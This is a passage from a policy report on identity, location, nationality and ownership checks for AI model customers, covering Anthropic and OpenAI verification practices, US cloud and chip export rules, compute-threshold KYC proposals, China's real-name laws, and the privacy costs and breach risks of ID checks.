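Location is the easiest of the three to estimate, because a developer receives some evidence of it with every connection. Payment details add more evidence, and Anthropic tells customers whose cards fail to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin. But a billing country shows where someone has a bank account, which may not be where they are. Pupils in Toronto and Texas can also reach Claude through the same server in Virginia, so a connection doesn't always show which country the user is in.

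The time zone on a user's computer can expose a careless VPN user, because a VPN changes the IP address but not the computer's clock. However, users can easily change the time zone themselves. China and Singapore also keep the same time, so the clock's time can't distinguish an office in Shanghai from one in Singapore, though the name of the time zone in the computer's settings might.

Nationality is harder to establish, because ordinary use of a model produces no direct evidence of it, so someone has to produce a document. A passport shows nationality, but most driver's licenses don't. (A few US states issue enhanced licenses only to citizens.) Anthropic and OpenAI accept ordinary licenses for their ID checks, so a founder can pass without revealing her nationality. Even a passport wouldn't always have settled whether its holder could use Fable 5 in June. A US passport would have been enough,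 but an Indian one wouldn't have shown whether its holder also had a green card.

A developer can't reliably infer a customer's nationality, location or ownership from either of the other two. A French engineer in Chicago has an American IP address and perhaps an American bank card. A company run by three Canadians in Vancouver may belong to a group in Beijing.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

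Anthropic already refused to serve customers in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions were using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Since September 2025, it has also barred any organization whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). This includes organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

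The word "indirectly" makes the rule difficult to apply. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of the tutoring firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company a 42% share in the firm's profits, which is less than half. But the Shanghai company still controls the firm, because it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the firm's other owners. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership, though its broader wording about control should cover this case.

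The rule also depends little on anyone's nationality. If a Chinese citizen living in California owned the whole tutoring firm herself, no company headquartered in China would own any of it.

Some payment companies and online banks check ownership directly. For businesses in Singapore, Stripe's *Beneficial Ownership Verification for Holding Companies* requires documents from every person with a share of 25% or more. If a holding company owns more than 25%, the business must also upload that company's registry document and name the people behind it. Revolut asks business customers to list every layer of owners.

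A list of individual owners wouldn't be enough to enforce Anthropic's rule. A large company listed on the Shanghai stock exchange may have no individual shareholder with 25%, so its foreign subsidiary could truthfully report that no individual owns that much. Anthropic needs to know about the parent company, which would appear in the registry documents.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how the company checks ownership, and its published requirements for the business check don't include a list of owners. Staff can look a company up by its registration number, and in some countries the register lists the direct shareholders. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, so Anthropic could probably ask a suspicious customer for more information.

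Anthropic seems to rely heavily on finding violators after they sign up. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ant Financial, a Chinese company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* adds that employees reached the accounts through the company's intranet. ByteDance reportedly reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and used them through VPNs. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

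To find such accounts, Anthropic reportedly watches for signs such as the time zone of a user's computer. Its programming tool, Claude Code, also contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described the code as an experiment from March to prevent account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had replaced it.

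A time zone is evidence of location, which is only a rough substitute for ownership. It can help catch a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that passes its accounts to engineers in China. But if the subsidiary's own staff use Claude in Singapore, their time zone will look normal, even though the rule bars them too. An American consultant visiting Shanghai for a week could be flagged despite having no Chinese owner.

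The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Some of the companies in the Financial Times report used Claude this way, including through Microsoft's Azure. On platforms where the cloud provider handles both the account and the traffic, Anthropic may see neither the customer's time zone nor its company register entry, and has to depend on the provider to notice a banned customer.

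### Has anyone started collecting nationality?

Some observers expected the June order to lead to nationality checks, but the dates don't support linking the order to Anthropic's possible ID checks for Claude users. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that Anthropic might be preparing to bring Fable 5 back. However, Anthropic published the revised privacy policy on June 8, four days before the order and one day before it released the model, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. According to Anthropic's summary, the changes also applied only to consumer accounts and not to the Claude Developer Platform, where customers use the API.

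Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide, so Anthropic no longer needed to distinguish Americans from other users. Its published requirements for identity and business checks don't include a question about nationality. Customers who choose to verify with a passport reveal their nationality to Persona, but this falls short of a developer asking every customer and keeping the answer. A developer could also ask selected customers privately, for example when negotiating a large contract, so published rules don't show whether any company has begun to do so.

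The government could issue a similar order again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. If the next order also covers foreign persons, a developer that has kept a passport record for every verified customer will know the nationality of one of the tutoring firm's founders, but it will still have to cut off the pupils because it won't know theirs.

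## What would know-your-customer laws require?

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary. OpenAI could drop its ID check, as it dropped its application reviews in 2022. A know-your-customer (KYC) law would set a minimum for what companies must learn about their customers and how long they must keep that information. American rules and proposals have mostly concerned companies that rent out computing power rather than those that sell access to finished models. China's real-name rules cover some model users.

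### How well KYC works in banking

A US bank must identify its customers and their beneficial owners, assess their risk, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. It must also keep their identifying details for five years after an account closes. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would still have a record of who opened the tutoring firm's account long after deleting the pupils' questions.

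Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that few banks complied with the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

Once banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, people with money to hide began splitting it into smaller amounts, a tactic called structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime in itself.

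Shell companies are another weak point. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any identity documents. A bank that checks a company's papers depends partly on whoever set the company up. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

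The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. In 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that governments seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

That seizure rate is discouraging, but it measures how much money is recovered, not whether payments can be traced. A bank may know whose account received a payment even if the money is gone by the time police ask. The rate also leaves out criminals who avoided banks because of the checks.

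### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. The order targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before anyone can investigate. It covers "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose.

The Commerce Department asked for public comments that September, according to its export control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a second aim, to find out when foreigners use American clouds to train powerful AI models. Commerce combined the two aims in a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024 (National Law Review, 2024).

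According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would generally have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal had these main parts:

| Part | What it would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Customer identification program | Each provider writes down how it identifies customers and works out which ones are foreign |
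| Data on foreign customers | Name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number, and the IP addresses and times of logins |
| Beneficial owners | The same checks on anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it |
| Records | Providers keep them for two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Foreign resellers | The US provider makes sure they run their own identification programs, and stops dealing with those that don't |
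| AI training | Providers report to Commerce when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks |
| Special measures | Commerce can ban or restrict customers from particular countries, or particular foreign customers |
| Exemptions | Commerce can excuse providers that run an approved program for detecting abuse |

Executive Order 14110 provisionally set the threshold for the training reports at 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) on a very large cluster of chips. The identity checks had no such threshold and applied even to free trials.

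Suppose the tutoring firm rents its server from an American cloud company. If the firm is American and all four founders are US citizens, the cloud company only has to confirm those facts. If one founder lives in Mumbai, has only an Indian passport and owns 30% of the firm, the cloud company has to collect and verify the firm's details and hers.

The login records could be more useful than the names. If scam messages came from the firm's server on a Sunday night, the cloud company could see which IP address someone had used to manage it that evening. This might distinguish one founder from another, or a founder from a thief, which OpenAI's ID check can't do.

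But the proposal probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to verify the firm as an API customer. An ordinary API doesn't fit the definition of IaaS very well, because the firm sends text to OpenAI's model and gets text back, but can't install its own software on OpenAI's computers. (Some developers also let a model run code in a temporary workspace, which is closer to the definition.) The proposal would have covered a foreign scammer who rented an American server to run a downloaded model, even if the scammer had no account with any model developer.

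### What happened to the proposal

Commerce had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending the instruction to collect AI training reports. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce still had a legal basis for requiring customer identification.

In 2026, Commerce and Congress concentrated on a related problem. Export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. Several measures address this, and they are easy to confuse with the 2024 proposal:

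| Measure | Latest status | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity rule, January 2024 | Proposed, with no final version by the end of 2025 | Who a cloud company's foreign customers and their owners are |
| Chip export rule, January 2026 | In force | Which remote users in listed countries will use the exported chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026; related language in a defense bill in December | Nothing yet, because it only lets Commerce write rules |
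| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nothing, because reporting is voluntary |
| Data center rule, November 2026 | In force | Where the parent companies of certain customers have their headquarters |

Under the January 2026 rule, Commerce decides case by case whether exporters may sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists KYC and remote-access safeguards among the conditions. Exporters have to identify their customers' remote end users located in listed countries of concern (Mayer Brown, 2026). The rule therefore extends to the direct customer's own users, which is unusual. If a similar rule applied to OpenAI's API, OpenAI would have to ask the tutoring firm about its pupils.

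The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill wouldn't require providers to learn more about their customers, so a provider that knew little about them would have little to report.

### Power over remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce the power it arguably lacked when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June. The bill would let Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to controlled items, issue licenses and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to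 the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill covers a foreign person who uses a network to reach an item subject to US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The bill lets Commerce decide which items, countries and uses to control. A pupil in Toronto who sends a question to a model running on a chip in Virginia might fit this definition, so Commerce could perhaps extend its rules to model APIs. The sponsors say they have a much narrower target, mainly Chinese companies that rent computing power for AI.

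How far the bill reaches depends on its final wording. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Congress may also pass something different. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defense bill. One includes language backed by McCormick about Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. Congress had not yet passed the package.

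### The data center rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not wait for Congress before announcing a rule on November 15 that was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19.

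BIS already had power over chip exports, so the rule controls the chips rather than remote access itself. A company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a legal alert, concludes that this narrows but doesn't entirely reverse BIS's old position that cloud computing isn't an export.

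"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provided this much to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

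A data center operator mainly needs to know where a customer's ultimate parent is based, which is simpler in some ways than Anthropic's ownership rule. If a Shanghai company controlled the tutoring firm through a Singapore holding company, as in the earlier example, the firm would count as one of these customers because its ultimate parent is in China. Nobody would have to calculate indirect stakes, and the operator wouldn't need to know any founder's name.

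The tutoring firm would use far fewer than 760 H100s. But the threshold applies to access at one data center or several linked ones, and if it counts all customers with Chinese parent companies together, the operator has to know about the small ones too. It is also unclear whether a company that only buys answers from a model counts as receiving computing power.

The same rule removed a 2025 classification for the weights of certain AI models. BIS had already announced it wouldn't enforce that classification. The June order against Anthropic's models was therefore something of an exception to controls that mostly cover chips.

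### Egan and Heim's threshold

The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to check the identity of every foreign customer. A few months earlier, Egan and Heim had suggested thorough checks only for customers, American or foreign, who use enough computing power to train a frontier model.

One proposal was to set the first threshold for identity checks at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Cloud companies already charge by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total computing use without looking at its data. They can multiply the number of chips by the hours used and by each chip's speed.

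Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common estimate for GPT-4. If a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it reaches the threshold after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach on about day 29 and day 46. A customer who reaches 100% without passing the checks loses access. The cloud company would usually know much earlier, because customers normally talk to its sales team before renting 10,000 chips.

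The checks would resemble a bank's. The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the nationality, home address and ID number of every beneficial owner. It would compare these with official registers, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than current frontier models need.

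The purpose is the hardest of these to verify. Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some offer services that technically prevent them from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest judging the purpose by the type of chips, how they are connected and how long they run, which tend to differ between training and other uses.

The threshold would also need regular updates. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to double every 6 to 12 months. At that rate it would grow 8-fold to 64-fold in three years, so a threshold fixed at the level of GPT-4 would soon catch many customers who were far from the frontier. More efficient training methods, however, might allow a dangerous model to stay below the threshold.

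### Splitting a training run

A public threshold encourages structuring, which means splitting work to stay below the threshold. In the example above, a customer could divide the work equally among five cloud companies. Each would see only 20% of the threshold, so none would send even the first warning.

Egan and Heim want cloud companies to compare their customer lists. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, but US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause problems. Companies could also use private set intersection, a technique that shows two companies which entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. This would catch someone who used the same company name at five cloud companies. To catch someone who used a different shell company at each, the lists would have to include the shell companies'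 owners, and the cloud companies would need to have identified those owners correctly.

Evading the rules by splitting a training run across five companies would be slow and awkward, because training a large model works best on thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which leaves few borderline cases to investigate.

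### Who trained the model, and who used it

If the scheme works, investigators can find out which company trained a large model on rented chips and who owns that company. This depends on the cloud provider reporting the company or keeping records. Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should also cover companies that train on chips they own.

None of this helps to trace a scam message. OpenAI is already publicly known as the developer of GPT-5, and knowing that doesn't help identify the customer who asked GPT-5 to write the message. Egan and Heim explicitly exclude the computing power that a finished model uses to answer requests, though they mention that later rules could cover it.

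The distillation cases show the same limit. If DeepSeek had trained a model on rented American chips, a compute rule might have revealed the training run. But the rule wouldn't have linked the 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, because those went through Anthropic's API under other people's accounts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help either, because the developer, not the API customer, rents or owns the chips that answer the requests.

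A person who runs a downloaded model on rented chips also uses far too little computing power to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. The 2024 proposal would have covered that person, but only if they were foreign and the cloud company was American.

### Microsoft's idea of a direct relationship

Microsoft proposed rules for model access in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Egan and Heim cite as a call for KYC. Microsoft's version required knowing the cloud that runs a powerful model, the customers who use the model, and which content AI has made.

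For sensitive uses, Microsoft wanted to require each company to know the customers it deals with directly, whether the company develops the model, provides the cloud service or makes the app. OpenAI would then have to know the tutoring firm, and the firm would have to know its pupils. If the firm bought the model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon would have to know the firm.

This division of work is sensible because each company checks the people it can reach. But it also spreads the records across companies, so an investigator has to go from one to the next, and a single careless company can leave a gap in the records. Tutoring probably wouldn't count as a sensitive use, so the pupils could stay anonymous.

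Microsoft sells both cloud computing and AI models, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than its smaller competitors. Egan and Heim welcome its support but recommend that the government get outside expertise so that the industry doesn't control its own regulation.

### China's real-name rules

China's rules apply more directly to end users. Article 24 of its Cybersecurity Law, in the original 2017 numbering, requires companies to get users' real identity information before providing certain services, including phone service, instant messaging and publishing information online.

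Since January 2023, Article 9 of China's "deep synthesis" regulation has required providers to verify users' real identities, for example with a mobile number, an ID card number or a company's registration code. Providers may not let unverified users publish information through the service. "Deep synthesis" is China's legal term for technology that generates text, images, sound or video.

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are less direct. A draft explicitly required users to provide real identity information, but the final version dropped that article. The final rules cover companies that offer AI to the public through an API. Under Article 14, providers that discover illegal use must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities, much as banks must report suspicious transactions. Article 11 bars providers from illegally keeping inputs and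 usage records that can identify a user.

If the tutoring firm offered its app to the public in China, it would probably have to verify the pupils itself, while the model developer could identify the firm from its registration code. A mobile number might be enough for a pupil. Chinese phone companies must identify the people who buy SIM cards, so a number can be traced to a name much more reliably than in OpenAI's phone check, though for a young child the name would often be a parent's.

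A verified phone number doesn't prove who typed the question. A pupil can use a parent's phone, and a criminal can pay someone to register a number.

### American, European and British rules for using models

At the end of 2025, US federal, EU and UK law imposed no general duty on model developers to verify their API customers' identities. Sanctions law bars American companies from dealing with listed people but largely lets each company decide how to comply. This is one reason OpenAI screens unverified names.

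The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require them to check customers' IDs. Developers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice from July 2025, which lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure they could use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to describe how they manage serious risks and to report serious incidents, but not to identify their customers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made operators of large computing clusters collect identifying information from customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, its identity checks would have covered people who train models but not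 people who use them.

Some rules require companies to check users' ages rather than their identities. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify their users' ages. The UK's Online Safety Act requires strong age checks for services that publish pornography, including AI services that generate it. If an age-check law covered the tutoring app, the firm would have to check each pupil's age, but an outside service might tell it only whether the pupil was old enough, without giving a name.

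The June 2026 order against Anthropic came closest to requiring a developer to check its users, but it set no procedure for distinguishing foreign persons from Americans.

### Would smaller companies be able to comply?

Identity checks cost small providers more per customer. If a compliance system cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), a provider with a million customers would pay $1 for each, while one with 10,000 customers would pay $100.

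In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned that the 2024 proposal could be burdensome and compared its duties to those in finance. They called its definition of cloud services "expansive". It would have included proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses into numbers, so many companies that have nothing to do with AI would have had to check their customers.

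Egan and Heim argue that a high threshold for computing power would limit the burden, because the checks would apply to few customers. The companies renting out that much computing power, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could easily afford the checks. So could their customers, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million.

A threshold works much less well for API access than for training, because customers can split requests far more easily than a training run. If a law required an ID check for anyone who spent more than $1,000 a month on a model, someone who wanted $200,000 worth of answers could open 201 accounts that each spent about $995. To link these accounts, the developer would have to know something about customers below the threshold. Like usage tiers, a spending threshold would also miss someone who wants help with a single piece of malware.

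A risk-based threshold makes more sense. The law could require verified identities only for models or features that could help someone do serious harm, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programs already do. The tutoring firm could use a model to explain fractions without a check, and a small developer whose models lacked such abilities would be exempt. Egan and Heim suggest something similar for cloud companies, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the riskiest customers.

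Checking only customers who use dangerous models would miss some common crimes that don't require such models. A scammer could give a false name and use a cheap model to write a fake bank notice, which takes no more skill than writing a real one. Catching the scammer would require checking ordinary customers, most of whom are harmless and some of whom would object to the loss of privacy.

### Would customers go elsewhere?

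Egan and Heim acknowledge that if the United States acted alone, privacy-conscious customers might move to providers in countries with weaker rules. There is already some sign of this among honest customers. Several developers said they would rather switch to Google or Anthropic than show OpenAI an ID. A law that covered all three companies would remove that option, but developers could still choose a foreign provider.

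Criminals can also download a model and run it themselves, so an identity law could make some misuse harder to trace than it is now. At present, an anonymous scammer who uses Claude leaves Anthropic with payment details, IP addresses and perhaps a flagged prompt. If the same scammer switches to a downloaded model on a home computer to avoid an ID check, no developer will have any of those records.

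ID checks are more worthwhile when the alternatives to the API are much worse. A downloaded model is probably good enough for writing scam messages, so an ID check would mostly lead scammers to switch to one. If an attack needs the best available model, the check might prevent it or at least slow it down. This is another reason for a risk threshold. The law would also have to change as downloadable models improved, because checking API customers achieves much less once anyone can download a model with the same ability.

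Rules for cloud companies could recover some of the lost evidence, because large models need expensive chips that many people would have to rent. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to identify some of those renters. But it covered only foreign customers, so an American scammer could have rented the same chips without an identity check.

For foreign providers, Egan and Heim suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards for banks and lists countries that don't meet them. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate, though Egan and Heim expect a scheme based on goodwill to work better. An international agreement might eventually stop a customer from avoiding an ID check by moving to a cloud company in another country, but it would have little effect on someone who already has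 the model and the hardware to run it.

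## What do identity checks cost the people who must pass them?

Most people who take an ID check have done nothing wrong, but some of them still fail it. Those who pass have given a photo of their passport, and perhaps a face scan, to a company they may never have heard of. They also can't use the restricted models anonymously.

### People who can't pass

OpenAI accepts only original physical IDs from countries on its list, so a founder's access depends on who issued her documents, not where she lives. An Iranian engineer in Berlin might have a passport that OpenAI refuses, but his German residence permit should work because OpenAI also accepts those. Someone visiting Berlin on a tourist visa has no residence permit to use instead. Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries". Both companies refuse temporary paper IDs, which many Americans carry while they wait for a new driver's license.

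Both also refuse digital IDs. This seems to be the developers' choice rather than a limit of Persona, which runs their checks. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* quotes Persona's description of its selfie check, which lists mobile driver's licenses among the documents people can use.

OpenAI tells rejected customers that nobody can manually override the result and that it can't give details about a specific decision. Some types of check allow a retry or an appeal. Anthropic has a help form for people who have used up their attempts and a separate appeal form for banned accounts.

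Customers can pass an ID check and still be turned down, according to two posts on OpenAI's forum. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer who signs as Mike L wrote that Persona confirmed his ID on August 8, 2025, but OpenAI still refused him access, without giving a reason or a second chance. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, posted in 2026, describes another customer who passed Persona's check. OpenAI's message to that customer gave two possible reasons for the failure: it couldn't verify the person's identity, which a better photo might fix, or the account was ineligible, which a better photo wouldn't change.

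These posts don't show how often checks fail, because people who pass without trouble rarely write about it. OpenAI also has a reason to say little about why it rejects someone. If it told a fraudster that he failed because his card and ID came from different countries, he would know what to change. But a company can have someone review a rejection without revealing what triggered it, as Anthropic's help form suggests.

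Sanctions screening produces another kind of mistake. *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026) includes a security researcher's emails with Rick Song, the CEO of Persona. Song wrote that more than 99% of the matches Persona finds on lists of sanctioned people and political figures are false. More than 40% of the false matches come from the same 20 list entries. Someone who shares a name with one of those entries could have trouble with every service that screens its customers.

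Song's figures cover all of Persona's customers. He said OpenAI's screening compares only names, birth dates and countries with sanctions and warning lists. Each company decides what to do about a match, so it need not reject the person. Some of Persona's other customers use face comparisons to dismiss false matches. This can help an innocent person whose name matches one on a list, but only if they give up more data.

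### Who holds the passport photo?

Persona collects IDs and selfies on behalf of the model developer. It tells users that the business requesting the check can see their documents and decides how long to keep them. Anthropic says the images stay with Persona, and that Anthropic staff can view them there when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but don't copy them.

OpenAI's guide to API verification doesn't explain who can see the images. The forum post *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* points out that Persona lets its business customers retrieve submitted IDs through an API. So OpenAI could presumably retrieve the IDs, though this doesn't show that it does.

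| Check | What the developer can see | How long the ID is stored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API organization | Presumably the ID and any selfie | Up to a year, according to Persona's CEO |
| Anthropic | The ID and selfie, on Persona's platform | No published period |
| ChatGPT age check | A birth date or an age estimate | Up to 7 days |

Song said Persona doesn't let any customer keep data for more than three years. Under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, Persona destroys face scans either after the check or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on the customer's instructions. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page didn't give a specific retention period.

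ChatGPT's age check shows that OpenAI can use an ID without seeing it. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona handles the ID or selfie and sends OpenAI only the birth date or age estimate.

The longer a company stores a customer's ID, the more likely it is to be stolen in a breach. If the company had a 1% chance of a breach each year (an invented figure), the risk would be about 3% for an ID stored for three years and about 0.02% for one deleted after seven days.

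Somebody has to keep a record to enforce OpenAI's limit of one verification per person. If OpenAI and Persona deleted everything after a year, a banned customer could then verify again. The companies could keep a scrambled version of the passport number instead of the photo, but the number usually changes when someone renews their passport. Recognizing a person who returns with a new document may require keeping a name and birth date, or a face scan.

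Face scans also create legal risks. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). In its policy, Persona asks US residents to waive their right to join a class action against it, and in some cases against its clients. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000 on their own, so the waiver, if courts enforce it, could weaken the law considerably.

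Face scans raise a question of consent under European law. A commenter on the forum post argued that customers can't freely consent if refusing means losing access to a model. OpenAI could reply that it only sometimes asks for a selfie and that unverified customers can keep using other models, but this reply is weaker for a customer whose product depends on the restricted model.

### What has leaked so far

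In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen data about people who had contacted its support or safety teams. The breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs (The Record, *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach*). The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos (SecurityWeek, *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*), but Discord said their numbers were incorrect and part of an attempt to extort money.

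The photos came from a customer-support vendor that used them to review appeals about users' ages, so the people exposed had been trying to correct a decision about their account. This is a problem for anyone who wants fairer ID checks, because a human can't review a rejected ID without seeing it. Anthropic reduces the risk by letting staff view the ID on Persona's platform instead of making another copy.

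Persona had a much less serious incident in February 2026, when researchers found nearly 2,500 files of its website code on a public server (Gioino, 2026). The code described 269 possible checks, including face comparisons with watchlists. Persona later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), wrote that no ID photos leaked. An engineer created the test site on February 4. On February 16, Persona took it down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the researchers' article. Harris argued that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form, but admitted that Persona's rules for test sites had been unclear.

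The incident shows a lapse in how Persona managed a test site, but it is only weak evidence about how well the company protects passport photos, which it stores elsewhere. The company's assurances are also hard to check, and Celeste noted that outsiders could not verify most of Song's claims.

A model developer's other suppliers can also expose customer data. OpenAI reported a breach at Mixpanel, which analyzed how people used OpenAI's API website. The breach affected limited data about some API users, but no government IDs.

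### Losing anonymity

A reporter might use a model to translate leaked documents, and a dissident might use one to edit a pamphlet. If they pay by card, anyone who can get records from both the model developer and the bank can already learn their names. An ID check makes the bank's records unnecessary, because the developer can obtain the name itself.

Governments ask for this information. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for data such as names and account details and disclosed data in 146 cases. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62. In the same period, Anthropic received 20 requests for account data and provided data in seven cases. It received two requests for content and provided data in both. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account data, almost three times as many as in the previous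 half-year. These figures aren't limited to API customers.

Some of these investigations are easy to support. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first publicly known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. Investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several sites that shared images of child sexual abuse, and they have since arrested a suspect.

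The US government has also tried to identify people who criticized its immigration enforcement on Reddit and X. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*, the government used administrative summonses, which don't need a judge's approval, and withdrew them when people challenged them in court. In at least two cases, the Justice Department then sought grand jury subpoenas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group quoted by Reason (2026), called such demands unlawful. These reports concern social media companies, but a model developer that has verified its customers' names could receive the same kind of demand.

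The critics could go to court only because they knew about the demands. Anthropic promises to tell users when someone requests their data, except where the law forbids it or in rare cases such as emergencies. It also generally asks officials who want data about an API customer to contact that customer first. A pupil's privacy at the tutoring firm might therefore depend on whether the four founders are willing to resist a subpoena. OpenAI requires valid legal process too, except when it believes someone's life or physical safety is in danger.

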